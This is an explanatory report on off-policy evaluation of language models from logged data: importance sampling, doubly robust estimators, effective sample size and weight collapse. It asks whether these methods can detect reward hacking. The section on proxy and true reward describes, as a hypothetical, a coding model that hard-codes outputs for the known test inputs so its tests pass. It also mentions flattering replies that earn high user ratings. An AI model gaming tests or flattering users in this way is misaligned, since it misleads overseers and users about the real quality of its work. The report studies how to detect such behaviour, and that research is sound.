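# Off-policy evaluation of language models from logged data, and whether it can detect reward hacking

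## What is off-policy evaluation, and why use it on language models?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of what one decision-making system did to estimate how well a different system would perform. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by collecting scores for its actions. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and it gives each possible action a probability for a given input. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could write to a given prompt.

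Suppose a company ran an assistant last month and kept 100,000 exchanges, each with a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user. It now has a new model and wants to know how the same users would have rated it. The stored exchanges are the *log*. Last month's model is the *logging policy* (many papers write "behaviour policy"), the new model is the *target policy*, and the rating, scored 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down, is the *reward*. The company could give the new model to users and collect their ratings, which is *on-policy evaluation*. An A/B test does this with users split at random between the two models. Off-policy evaluation instead tries to estimate the new model's ratings from the log.

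A simple example shows why this is possible. Suppose the assistant gives either short or long answers. The old model wrote short answers 80% of the time, and users liked 70% of the short answers and 50% of the long ones, for an average of 66%. The new model writes the same sort of answers but makes 70% of them long. Weighting the old ratings by the new proportions gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 56%, so the company can predict a drop of ten percentage points before any user has seen the new model. If the new model answered with a table instead, the log would hold no ratings of tables, and the company could not use it to estimate how users would rate them. The log would lack *coverage*, which is the extent to which the logging policy produces the responses that the target policy produces.

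### Actions and records

In a web shop the action is a ranked list of products, but with a language model the analyst has to choose what counts as an action. The smallest candidate is the token, the word fragment that the model emits at each step. Users rate whole answers, though, so Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the entire response as one action. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a coarser action at each turn, which combines the tool the system used (web search, code execution, email) with the style of its reply. The study makes no claim about the value of an entire long conversation. For agents, meaning models that act over many steps, the logged unit can be a complete run. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give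 the example of a simulated shop in which the model reads a page, writes a search or a click, receives the next page and so on, with the reward summed over the run.

These action sets differ in size. A handful of tools and styles gives a few dozen actions, while ranking five products out of a hundred gives about nine billion. For a response of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are roughly 10^940 possible sequences. The larger the set, the less likely the log is to contain what the target policy would do, and the noisier the estimate.

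A usable record has four parts: the prompt (with everything else the model saw, such as earlier turns or retrieved documents), the response, the logging policy's probability of choosing that response, and the outcome. The outcome can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but other measures also work. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), people re-rank a list of responses, and the policy scores 1 when its first choice matches theirs.

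Logs tend to lack the probability of each action. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, describes production systems whose normal traffic carried no action probabilities, so the analysis had to use traffic the company had set aside for random exploration. Language models usually sample their responses, so the probabilities exist when a response is generated, but Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that commercial interfaces often withhold them. The health-coaching study fitted classifiers to estimate how likely the old system had been to pick each tool and style, so its off-policy estimate depends on those estimates too.

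Even a log with all four parts can mislead if users chose the model themselves. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses the model known for it and then rates it generously. Differences in average ratings between models would then partly reflect differences between their users. Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining a small experiment that assigns models at random with replaying each model on the stored prompts. Under their assumptions, these two steps are enough to determine each model's value, and the large log only makes the estimate more precise. The result holds for single exchanges but fails over repeated rounds, where a user's hidden preferences affect later prompts and therefore what the model writes.

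### Screening candidates before a live test

Recommender and advertising companies used off-policy evaluation well before anyone tried it on chatbots, and their experience is the best evidence that it can be useful in production. At the advertising company Criteo, A/B tests usually ran for several weeks, and engineers first had to bring each prototype up to production standard. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, wanted to reject poor prototypes earlier, before they lost money or broke something. They tested whether logged data was good enough for this on 39 finished A/B tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they compared the gain in clicks that an estimator predicted from the old policy's log with the gain measured in the live test.

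A standard estimator's predictions had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results, and it missed 64% of the real improvements. The best of the team's own versions reached a correlation of 0.49 and missed 16%. That is accurate enough to sort candidates, but well short of the accuracy one would want for a release decision.

At Adyen, a payments company, the problem with live tests was that 58% of them came out flat or inconclusive, and these took up more than 20 weeks of experimentation a year. Its recommender system picks adjustments to a transaction that make the bank more likely to authorise it. Egg compared off-policy estimates with a year of A/B tests and found correlations above 0.8 in every week for two estimators that reweight the log. Two methods that relied on a fitted model of the reward did much worse, as one had a negative correlation and the other had roughly none. The noise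 in the reweighted estimates mostly went away only at around a million transactions, whereas the benchmark that Landesberg and Narayan built for language models has 4,961 prompts.

Both companies use the estimates to filter candidates, then make the final decision from a live test. They also agree that rejecting a good candidate is worse than passing a bad one. Passing a bad candidate wastes a few weeks until the A/B test reveals the problem, but nobody discovers that a good candidate was rejected because it never reaches the test.

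### Whether the new model can run, and who can grade it

How much off-policy evaluation has to offer depends on what else the evaluator could do.

Sometimes nobody can run the new policy. *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (2017) gives the example of drug administration, where there are few patients to test on and a poor dosing rule can kill. The log is then the only data available, and the textbook theory developed around this situation. Some agents come close to it because, as Liu and colleagues note, a live run uses up budget and may have irreversible side effects.

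At the other extreme, the evaluator can run the new policy and grade it immediately, as with a model that plays a word game or solves arithmetic problems with known answers. Running the policy is then better than estimating its performance from another policy's logs, which saves some computation at most. These cases are still valuable to researchers, who can compare each off-policy estimate with the new policy's measured performance.

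Most language-model evaluation falls in between, because the evaluator can run the new model but cannot easily observe the outcome. Sending 5,000 stored prompts to a new model takes an afternoon and affects no users. Finding out whether the users would have been satisfied, or whether an expert would accept the answers, takes people and time. Landesberg and Narayan start from the observation that generating responses with a language model is cheap compared with grading them, whereas the standard theory assumes that the new policy cannot run. In their benchmark, a trusted grade costs 16 times as much as a score from a cheap automated judge, and even the trusted grade comes from GPT-5 rather than a human expert. Xiang and colleagues add that human labels lag behind the models. Developers already want to evaluate their next model by the time annotators finish with the current one.

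The company in the example is short of grades, and the log is useful because it contains some, though only for the old model's responses. The company can reweight these grades towards what the new model would write. Or it can collect fresh responses from the new model and have a cheap judge score them, after checking the judge against the grades in the log. It can also combine the two methods. Scoring fresh responses avoids the problem that the old model seldom wrote what the new one writes, but the result then depends on the judge's accuracy.

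Replaying stored prompts works less well when a model acts in several steps, because later prompts depend on earlier actions. *The Replay Gap* (2026) studies systems that switch models partway through a run, and evaluations that score the switch by assuming the rest of the recorded run would have stayed the same. After early upgrades, the new model's actions diverged from the recorded ones almost at once. From that point, the stored pages and tool outputs come from a run that the new model would not have produced.

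### Proxy reward, true reward and hacked policies

So far, "reward" has meant whatever the log records, but to discuss reward hacking we need to distinguish two kinds. The *proxy reward* is the score that someone records or optimises in place of what they want. The *true reward* measures what they want, and it is often expensive to obtain or missing from the log.

Take a model that writes code. The proxy is whether its program passes the unit tests supplied with the task; the true reward is whether the program is correct, which a reviewer can establish in half an hour. Say the current model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and is correct on 55%. A new model has learned to recognise which inputs the tests use and to return the expected outputs for just those. It passes on 85% of tasks and is correct on 40%. That is a *hacked policy*: its proxy reward is higher than a reference policy's while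 its true reward is lower. (The reference here is the current model.)

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, uses this definition and distinguishes hacking from three other ways a policy can change. If proxy and truth both rise, the training has worked as intended, and if both fall, the policy is bad. A policy may also drift, which means it behaves differently but stays about as competent as before.

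The definition concerns averages, so a model can hack on some tasks without counting as a hacked policy. For example, a model that cheats on one task in a hundred but has honestly improved at the other ninety-nine will probably have a higher true reward than its predecessor. Anyone worried about such a model needs a measurement other than the average.

User ratings are only a proxy for value to the user. Landesberg and Narayan mention the "You're absolutely right!" style of reply, which scores high on cheap measures and low on that value. If last month's users gave flattery a thumbs up, an off-policy estimate of the thumbs-up rate could be exact and still lead developers to choose the more flattering model. Better statistics would not help, because the thumbs-up rate is the wrong quantity to estimate.

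A live test protects Criteo and Adyen from their filter's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against reward hacking if it measures the same proxy, because a hacked policy scores well on that test too. For a company screening for hacking, letting a hacked policy through is a worse error than discarding a good one, whereas the reverse is true for Criteo and Adyen.

### What "detecting" a hacked policy could mean

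Detecting reward hacking can mean estimating that the policy's true reward fell, which this report calls *detecting the loss*. This is ordinary off-policy evaluation with the true reward as the outcome. In the coding example, the company would need reviewers' verdicts on at least some of the old model's programs, and the old model would need to have written enough programs of the kind the new model writes. With both, the estimate might be near 40%, and the company would know it had a problem but not what kind, because a model that had forgotten how to write recursive functions could have the same estimate.

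*Detecting the change* requires much less information. Prompts, responses and the two models' probabilities are enough, with no reward of either sort. If the new model gives almost no probability to most of what the old one wrote, its behaviour has changed. But training is meant to change behaviour. This test would flag a model that started adding type annotations to every function, even if its programs were no worse.

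The third meaning is *attribution*, which is showing that the change is hacking rather than improvement, harmless drift or a loss of skill. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* addresses this question. By definition, a hacked policy is one whose proxy reward went up while its true reward went down. If the log contains both rewards and has enough coverage, one can estimate both changes, so attribution is in principle no harder than estimation. But most logs contain only the proxy reward. Attribution then has to rely on some feature of the behaviour that hacked policies show and harmless ones do not, and the definition doesn't guarantee that such a feature exists.

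## How do the estimators work?

In a simple example, many users send the same prompt, and the assistant can reply only with answer A or answer B. The old model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the new model gives each 50% of the time. The log holds ten records. Nine users received A, and six of them gave a thumbs up. One user received B and gave a thumbs up. The company wants to know what share of the new model's replies would get a thumbs up.

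The plain average of the log is 0.7, which describes the old model. For the new model, the four standard estimators give 0.625, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.73.

### Importance sampling

Write π(y|x) for the target policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, μ(y|x) for the logging policy's probability, and r(x, y) for the average reward of that response. On one prompt, the target policy's average reward is a sum over all possible responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

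Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ μ(y|x) × [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × r(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average under the *logging* policy. The log is a sample from that policy, so one can estimate the average by multiplying each logged reward by the ratio in brackets, which is the *importance weight* w, and taking the mean over the n records:

V_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

This is *importance sampling*, often called inverse propensity scoring. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

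In the example, each record of A has weight 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the record of B has weight 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is (6 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5) / 10 = 0.625. (That this equals the weight of A is a coincidence.)

Importance sampling is *unbiased*, which means that the estimates would average out to the true value if the company could collect many such logs. Any one log can still give a poor estimate, because the *variance*, the spread of the estimates from log to log, can be large. Here, a single user supplied 40% of the total. If that user had given a thumbs down, the estimate would have been 0.375.

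The derivation needs two conditions. One is coverage, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) states as a requirement that the logging policy give some probability to every response the target policy could produce. Without it, μ could be zero, and the estimator divides by μ. Suppose the new model wrote a third answer, C, 20% of the time, and the old model never wrote it. No record would contain the reward of C, and the sum would count it as zero. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text a positive probability, so the condition holds in theory, but a response with probability 10^−60 will not appear in any log.

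The other condition is that the probabilities are correct. Suppose that A earns a thumbs up 70% of the time and B 80% of the time, which makes the new model's true rate 0.75. If the company wrongly believed that the old model gave B 10% of the time, it would weight each B by 5. As the log grew, the estimate would approach 1.11, which is impossible for a success rate.

### Scoring a logged response under the new model

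For a real response, someone has to compute these probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

To score a logged response, an engineer feeds the new model the prompt followed by the response, and records the probability the model assigns to each logged token given the text before it. Scoring always continues from the logged token, even if the model assigned a higher probability to a different one. This is called *teacher forcing*, a term from training, where a model also predicts each token from the correct preceding text rather than from its own predictions. Because all the tokens are known in advance, a transformer can score every position in one pass,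 which is much faster than generating a response of the same length.

Suppose a logged response has three tokens. The old model gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying each set gives the whole response a probability of 0.24 under the old model and 0.18 under the new one, so its weight is 0.18/0.24 = 0.75. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product for a few hundred tokens is too small for a computer to store accurately.

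The old model's probabilities have to be the ones it actually sampled from. Most systems adjust the raw probabilities before sampling, for example with a *temperature* setting that makes likely tokens even more likely or a cut-off that removes unlikely ones. Using the raw probabilities then gives the wrong weights. At temperature zero, the model always picks its top token, so μ is 1 for one response and 0 for all others, and the log covers almost nothing that a different model would write. If the two models split text into tokens differently, an old response has to be re-split before the new model can score it. The score is only approximate, because the new model could have produced the same text from other token sequences.

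### Dividing by the total weight

Averaged over the logging policy, the importance weight is exactly 1, because Σ μ × (π / μ) = Σ π = 1. Ten weights should therefore add up to about 10. In the example they add up to 8.125, because B turned up once when one would expect it twice. Importance sampling divides by 10 anyway, as if the missing 1.875 were made up of thumbs down. The *self-normalised* estimator, also known as weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights:

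V_SN = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 6.25 / 8.125 = 0.77.

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes two problems with plain importance sampling that this division removes. First, an estimate can fall outside the range of the rewards. Ten thumbs up, six for A and four for B, would give an estimated success rate of 1.375. Second, the estimate depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose the company scores a thumbs up as 0 and a thumbs down as −1, then adds 1 at the end to return to the usual scale. Importance sampling now gives 0.81 for the ten records instead of 0.625, although the users' feedback is the same. The self-normalised estimator gives 0.77 either way, because it is a weighted average of the observed rewards.

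The self-normalised estimator is somewhat biased because it is a ratio of two noisy quantities. It is still *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the true value as the log grows. In the example, the bias is only about half a percentage point with ten records. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, such as grid worlds and a driving game, and found the self-normalised form usually more accurate than the unbiased one. But in the synthetic tests of *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalisation helped in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and sometimes slightly increased the error.

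Self-normalisation also doesn't repair a lack of coverage. With the unlogged answer C, the weights would average 0.8 instead of 1, and dividing by their sum would mean assuming that users like C as much as they like the other answers. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the old system chose its actions uniformly from a limited range. As a new policy moves towards or past the edge of that range, the sum of the weights shrinks and the self-normalised estimate rises. Picking the policy with the highest estimate would then favour policies whose actions the logs cover poorly.

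### Predicting the rewards instead

The *direct method* does without weights. An analyst fits a *reward model* r̂(x, y), which predicts the reward of any response to any prompt, and averages its predictions over what the target policy would write:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, y)

Suppose the company has a reward model from earlier data that predicts 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. The direct method gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, without using the ten ratings. Real language models have too many possible responses to sum over, so an evaluator samples some from the new model and averages their predicted rewards. A language model that grades answers can serve as r̂.

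The direct method has low variance because it has no large weights, but its accuracy depends entirely on the reward model. Its bias is the average error of r̂ on the target policy's responses, while the data used to fit r̂ come mostly from the old policy's responses. As Dudík and colleagues note, the fit may be good in regions that don't matter for the new policy and poor in those that do. Here four-fifths of the old model's traffic is A, so a reward model fitted to it would have much less data on B. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes how this problem worsens when there are very many actions, since the log then contains few or no examples of most of them and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds that the data generally give no good way to tell how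 large the bias is.

Wang shows in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* that no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of importance sampling by more than a constant factor if the inputs vary enough and the only assumptions about the rewards are bounds on their size and noise. Real rewards are rarely that arbitrary, since similar answers tend to get similar ratings, and a reward model can use this similarity to reduce the error.

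### Correcting the predictions with the log

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct it. For each record, the analyst compares the observed reward with the prediction, multiplies the difference by the importance weight, and adds the average of these corrections:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ))

The prediction for A was 0.7. Six thumbs up were each 0.3 above it, and three thumbs down were each 0.7 below it. These differences sum to −0.3, or −0.1875 after weighting. The single B was 0.4 above its prediction of 0.6, which becomes 1.0 after weighting. The average correction is (1.0 − 0.1875) / 10 ≈ 0.08, so the estimate is 0.65 + 0.08 = 0.73.

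The doubly robust method comes from survey statistics and medical research, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to evaluating policies. It tends to have lower variance than importance sampling because its weights multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards. Dudík and colleagues tested it on nine public classification datasets, treating the class labels as actions. For each example, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. They then estimated a new classifier's accuracy from these partial records and compared the estimate with the known accuracy. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had a large bias because its linear reward model was too simple. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates were closer to the true accuracy. The test conditions were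 mild, because each label was chosen uniformly from at most 26, so no weight could exceed 26.

The analyst should fit the reward model and compute the correction on different records. A model fitted to the ten records would predict the observed rates, 0.67 for A and 1.0 for B. Its errors on those records would cancel, so the correction would be zero and the doubly robust estimate would equal the direct method's 0.83.

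### What more data would do

If the true rates are 70% for A and 80% for B, the new model's true value is 0.75. The table gives each estimator's typical error (the root mean squared error over many possible logs), assuming the reward model keeps predicting 0.7 and 0.6.

| Estimator | Estimate from the ten records | Typical error, 10 records | Typical error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.625 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
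| Self-normalised | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Direct method | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.017 |

With ten records, the direct method is the most accurate of the four, even though its reward model is wrong about B. By 1,000 records it is the least accurate, because its error stays at 0.10 while the others shrink towards zero. The self-normalised and doubly robust estimators become more accurate than the direct method at around 30 records, and importance sampling does at around 66. If the company refitted the reward model as ratings came in, the direct method would converge too, because there are only two possible answers. With free text, the same answer rarely appears twice, so more data helps only as far as the reward model generalises correctly from one answer to another.

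A better reward model would hardly help the doubly robust estimator here, since even perfect predictions would only reduce its error at 1,000 records from 0.017 to 0.016. The remaining error comes from noise in the ratings, because users who receive the same answer disagree about it, and the weights also multiply that noise. Dudík and colleagues show that this part of the error disappears only when the prompt and response fully determine the reward. Unit test results come close to meeting that condition, unlike user ratings.

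### What "doubly robust" promises

The name refers to a guarantee about bias. Let μ̂ be the logging probability that the analyst uses and μ the true one. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average, over the target policy's responses, of

(1 − μ / μ̂) × (r̂ − r)

The first factor is the error in the logging probabilities and the second is the error in the reward model. If either is zero everywhere, the bias is zero, so the estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the reward model is correct. When the system has recorded its probabilities, the first factor is zero, and a poor reward model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

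The guarantee doesn't cover the case where both the reward model and the logging probabilities are wrong. Suppose again that the company believes the old model gave B 10% of the time instead of 20%, and that the reward model predicts 0.6 for B when the truth is 0.8. The doubly robust estimate then settles at 0.85, which is as far from the true value of 0.75 as the direct method's 0.65. If the company believed 5%, the estimate would settle at 1.05, three times as far from the truth as the direct method's.

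Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed how large the doubly robust estimator's error can be when both of its models are wrong. They simulated a survey in which half the answers were missing and the true average was 210. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined people's answers and whether they responded. The resulting models of answers and response were both wrong, but they looked reasonable, and each correlated at about 0.9 with the correct one. With samples of 1,000, the typical error was 1.72 for the reward model alone, 12.10 for (self-normalised) weighting alone and 157.21 for the standard doubly robust estimator. A few very large weights caused most of the error. When one of the two models was right, the doubly robust error was below 2. Kang and Schafer also tried several other doubly robust methods, and when both models were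 wrong, none did better than the reward model alone.

Their weights came from a fitted model of who responds. A company that records its language model's sampling probabilities can compute its weights without a fitted model, so it avoids this failure. The health-coaching study had to estimate its logging probabilities, so it is vulnerable to the same failure.

Recorded probabilities don't help with a response that isn't in the log. If answer C was never logged, the doubly robust estimator can't correct the reward model's prediction for C, so C's contribution to the estimate depends entirely on that prediction.

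### Several turns

In a conversation or an agent's run, the model acts, the environment responds, and the model acts again. The probability of the whole run depends on the probabilities of the environment's responses, such as a user's replies or the contents of web pages, which nobody can calculate. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a run as a product of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The environment terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The weight of a run is then the product of the weights of the model's actions, ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, where ρₜ is the target policy's probability of the action at turn t divided by the logging policy's.

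The simplest estimator multiplies the total reward of the run by this product. *Per-decision importance sampling* improves on it when rewards arrive along the way, by multiplying each reward only by the weights up to that point:

V_PDIS = ρ₁ r₁ + ρ₁ρ₂ r₂ + ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃ r₃ + …

The per-decision estimator multiplies each reward by the weights of only the actions taken up to that point, then averages the totals over runs. It remains unbiased because a later action cannot affect an earlier reward, and including the later weights would only add noise. Suppose a user receives A and then B, with the same probabilities as before at each turn, and gives a thumbs up both times. The run's weight is 0.625 × 2.5 = 1.56. The simple estimator counts both ratings at that weight, for a total of 3.13. The per-decision estimator counts the first at 0.625 and the second at 1.56, for a total of 2.19.

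A self-normalised version divides each weight by the average weight at that turn across the log. Voloshin and colleagues found that it tended to do best of the four importance-sampling variants they compared, though none of the 33 methods in their study was consistently best.

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to several turns by working backwards from the last one:

Vₜ = v̂ₜ + ρₜ (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − q̂ₜ)

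Here q̂ₜ is the predicted reward from turn t to the end of the run, given the action in the log, and v̂ₜ is the average of that prediction over the actions the target policy might take. The term in brackets is the difference between q̂ₜ and the sum of the reward received and the corrected estimate for the rest of the run. Setting all predictions to zero gives per-decision importance sampling. Good predictions reduce the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choice of actions. They do much less to reduce the variance from randomness in the rewards or in the environment's responses, and human users add a lot of both kinds of randomness.

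The per-decision form helps little when the only reward comes at the end. If a coding agent takes forty steps and its only reward depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, that reward is multiplied by the weights of all forty steps. The same is true within a single response if each token counts as an action. The user rates the finished text, so the weight on that rating is a product with one factor for every token.

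## Why do importance weights fail on long responses?

Suppose the old model gives each of two words a probability of 50%, while the new model gives the first word 55% and the second 45%. If the log contains the first word, its ratio is 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1, and if it contains the second, the ratio is 0.9. One such ratio hardly matters, but the weight of a response is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so a response with 500 such choices multiplies 500 factors of 1.1 or 0.9.

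The typical logged response contains 250 of each word, so its weight is 1.1^250 × 0.9^250 ≈ 0.08. The average weight has to be 1, so a few responses must have very large weights. A response with 275 first words has a weight of 12, and one with 300 has a weight of about 1,850. The new model writes 275 first words on average, so about half of its responses have at least that many, compared with only 1.4% of the old model's. In a log of 1,000 responses, about 14 therefore have to represent half of what the new model would write.

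*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon", because the variance of a product of ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps, or horizon. Self-normalisation often reduces the variance but does not generally remove the exponential growth. The paper's example is an agent on a ring of positions. The old policy tends to step clockwise, and the new policy tends to step anticlockwise with the same probability. Both policies visit every position equally often, which should make evaluation easy, but the variance of the weighted estimates still grows very quickly. If each policy steps in its preferred direction 60% of the time, the average squared weight after 50 steps is above 2,000.

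### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The ESS is n if all n weights are equal, and 1 if one record has all the weight. The ten records in the two-answer example had nine weights of 0.625 and one of 2.5, which gives an ESS of 66.0 / 9.77 ≈ 6.8. A weighted average over the log is therefore roughly as noisy as a plain average over 6.8 fresh responses from the new model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approximation holds when the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged.

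Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n² gives the ESS as a share of the log:

ESS / n = (mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

As the log grows, the mean of w approaches 1 and the mean of w² approaches its expected value, E[w²], known as the second moment. The variance of the weights is E[w²] − 1, and this variance is the *chi-squared divergence* χ² between the two policies. The share therefore approaches

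ESS / n → 1 / E[w²] = 1 / (1 + χ²)

In the two-answer example, E[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56, so for a large log, the effective sample size is about 64% of the actual size.

For the two-word choice, E[w²] = (1.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 1.01. If a response has n such tokens and they are independent, the second moment of its weight is 1.01ⁿ.

| Tokens | Second moment of the weight | What 1,000 records are worth |
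|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.64 | 608 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 137 |
| 500 | 145 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 0.000002 |

The information in the logged ratings halves with every 70 tokens of response length. At 500 tokens, 1,000 logged ratings provide about as much information as seven ratings of fresh responses, and an estimated success rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points. At 2,000 tokens, the company would need 440 million logged records to match the information in one fresh response.

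Real tokens are not independent, and their second moments differ. Many are close to forced, like the second half of a common phrase, and both models give them a probability near 1. If only 50 of the 500 tokens were real choices, each with a second moment of 1.01, the second moment of the response would be 1.64 instead of 145. But it can also be much larger than 145, because how much the models differ can depend on earlier tokens. Suppose both models open with a proof half the time and with an example half the time. After an example, their token probabilities are identical, but after a proof, each token has a second moment of 1.02. The average per token is still 1.01, but the second moment of the response is (1 + 1.02^500) / 2, or about 10,000. The large weights come from the kinds of response on which the models differ most, so an average over all tokens can make the log look much more useful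 than it is.

### Measured collapses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to evaluate a language model that chooses treatments for sepsis. Every four hours, the model picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. Restricting its output to these 25 options makes it possible to compute the exact probability of each. A patient's record contains about ten such decisions, far fewer than the number of tokens in a paragraph.

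The ESS for the untuned language model was 2.1 out of 500 patients, and one patient supplied 63% of the total weight. The team's own policy, which samples eight options from a model trained to imitate clinicians and picks among them by predicted outcome, had an ESS of 1.9. Even a small network that only imitated clinicians had an ESS of 2.46. The team had limited the ratio at each decision to between 1/20 and 20. These limits affected 89% of the ratios for the untuned language model but only 0.19% for the imitation network, so the imitation network's low ESS came mostly from moderate ratios that multiplied over the patient's stay.

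The effects are visible in the doubly robust value estimate for a policy that picks treatments at random, which was −1.5 even though outcomes range only from −1 to 1. The estimate for the team's own policy was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.97. This interval is narrow, but it comes from resampling the same 500 patients, so it doesn't account for courses of treatment that none of them received.

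Weights can collapse over an even shorter horizon if the individual ratios are large. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for preventing further strokes, with two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The ESS was 0.21% of the data. Doctors gave the rarest treatment to 1.7% of patients, so a policy that always chose it would have a ratio of about 59 at a single decision.

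For free text, the best measurements come from training. In reinforcement learning, one group of machines usually generates responses while another uses them to update the model. Waiting for the slowest responses wastes time, so many systems are *asynchronous*, meaning the first group keeps generating with an older copy of the model while the trainer updates the current one. The trainer then learns from another policy's log, and can correct for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the same importance weight that off-policy evaluation uses.

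Huang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using responses from a copy up to ten updates old. They capped each response's weight at 8 for training but calculated the ESS from the uncapped weights. The ESS declined and then collapsed, after which the distance between the two copies jumped and accuracy fell sharply. In longer runs, with up to 12,000 tokens and five tool calls per response, training with capped weights collapsed at a lag of only two updates.

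Huang and colleagues also intervened on the ESS, which helps test whether its fall causes the failure or is only a symptom of another one. They made the updates smaller as the ESS fell and subtracted a reference reward chosen to reduce variance. With these changes, the mathematics run stayed stable and reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% with fresh responses. Because they changed two things, the result supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the role of the ESS.

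Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the spread of the ratios for single tokens. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on arithmetic puzzles while an unchanged copy of the original generated the responses. By the eleventh update, the token-level ESS had fallen below half, so the second moment for one token was above 2, compared with 1.01 in the two-word example. At the same update, training with importance weights began to diverge from training with fresh responses.

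That was three updates earlier than would be expected if the log-ratios followed a bell curve. At the measured average shift, a bell curve would have left an ESS of about 74%, but a few tokens had much larger ratios than a bell curve allows. The learning rate was high and the runs were short, so the step number has little meaning for other systems. But the study compared copies of one model that were a handful of updates apart, and a company's assistant from last month and its successor would usually be much further apart.

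### Errors in the recorded probabilities

Errors in the probabilities also multiply over many tokens. A larger log reduces the noise described so far, but not the error from wrong probabilities, as the two-answer example showed.

When the log contains no probabilities, an analyst can fit a model of the logging policy. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated probabilities often gave more accurate results than the true ones in small grid worlds and simulated control tasks. This is encouraging where a simple model can describe the policy, but long text is much harder to model. In the sepsis study, the logging policy was a network fitted to clinicians' choices. The imitation network with an ESS of 2.46 had the same architecture and was fitted to the same choices from a different starting point, though it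 also used a lower temperature, which makes its most probable choices even more probable. If two models of the same clinicians can differ that much over ten decisions, either could differ as much from the clinicians.

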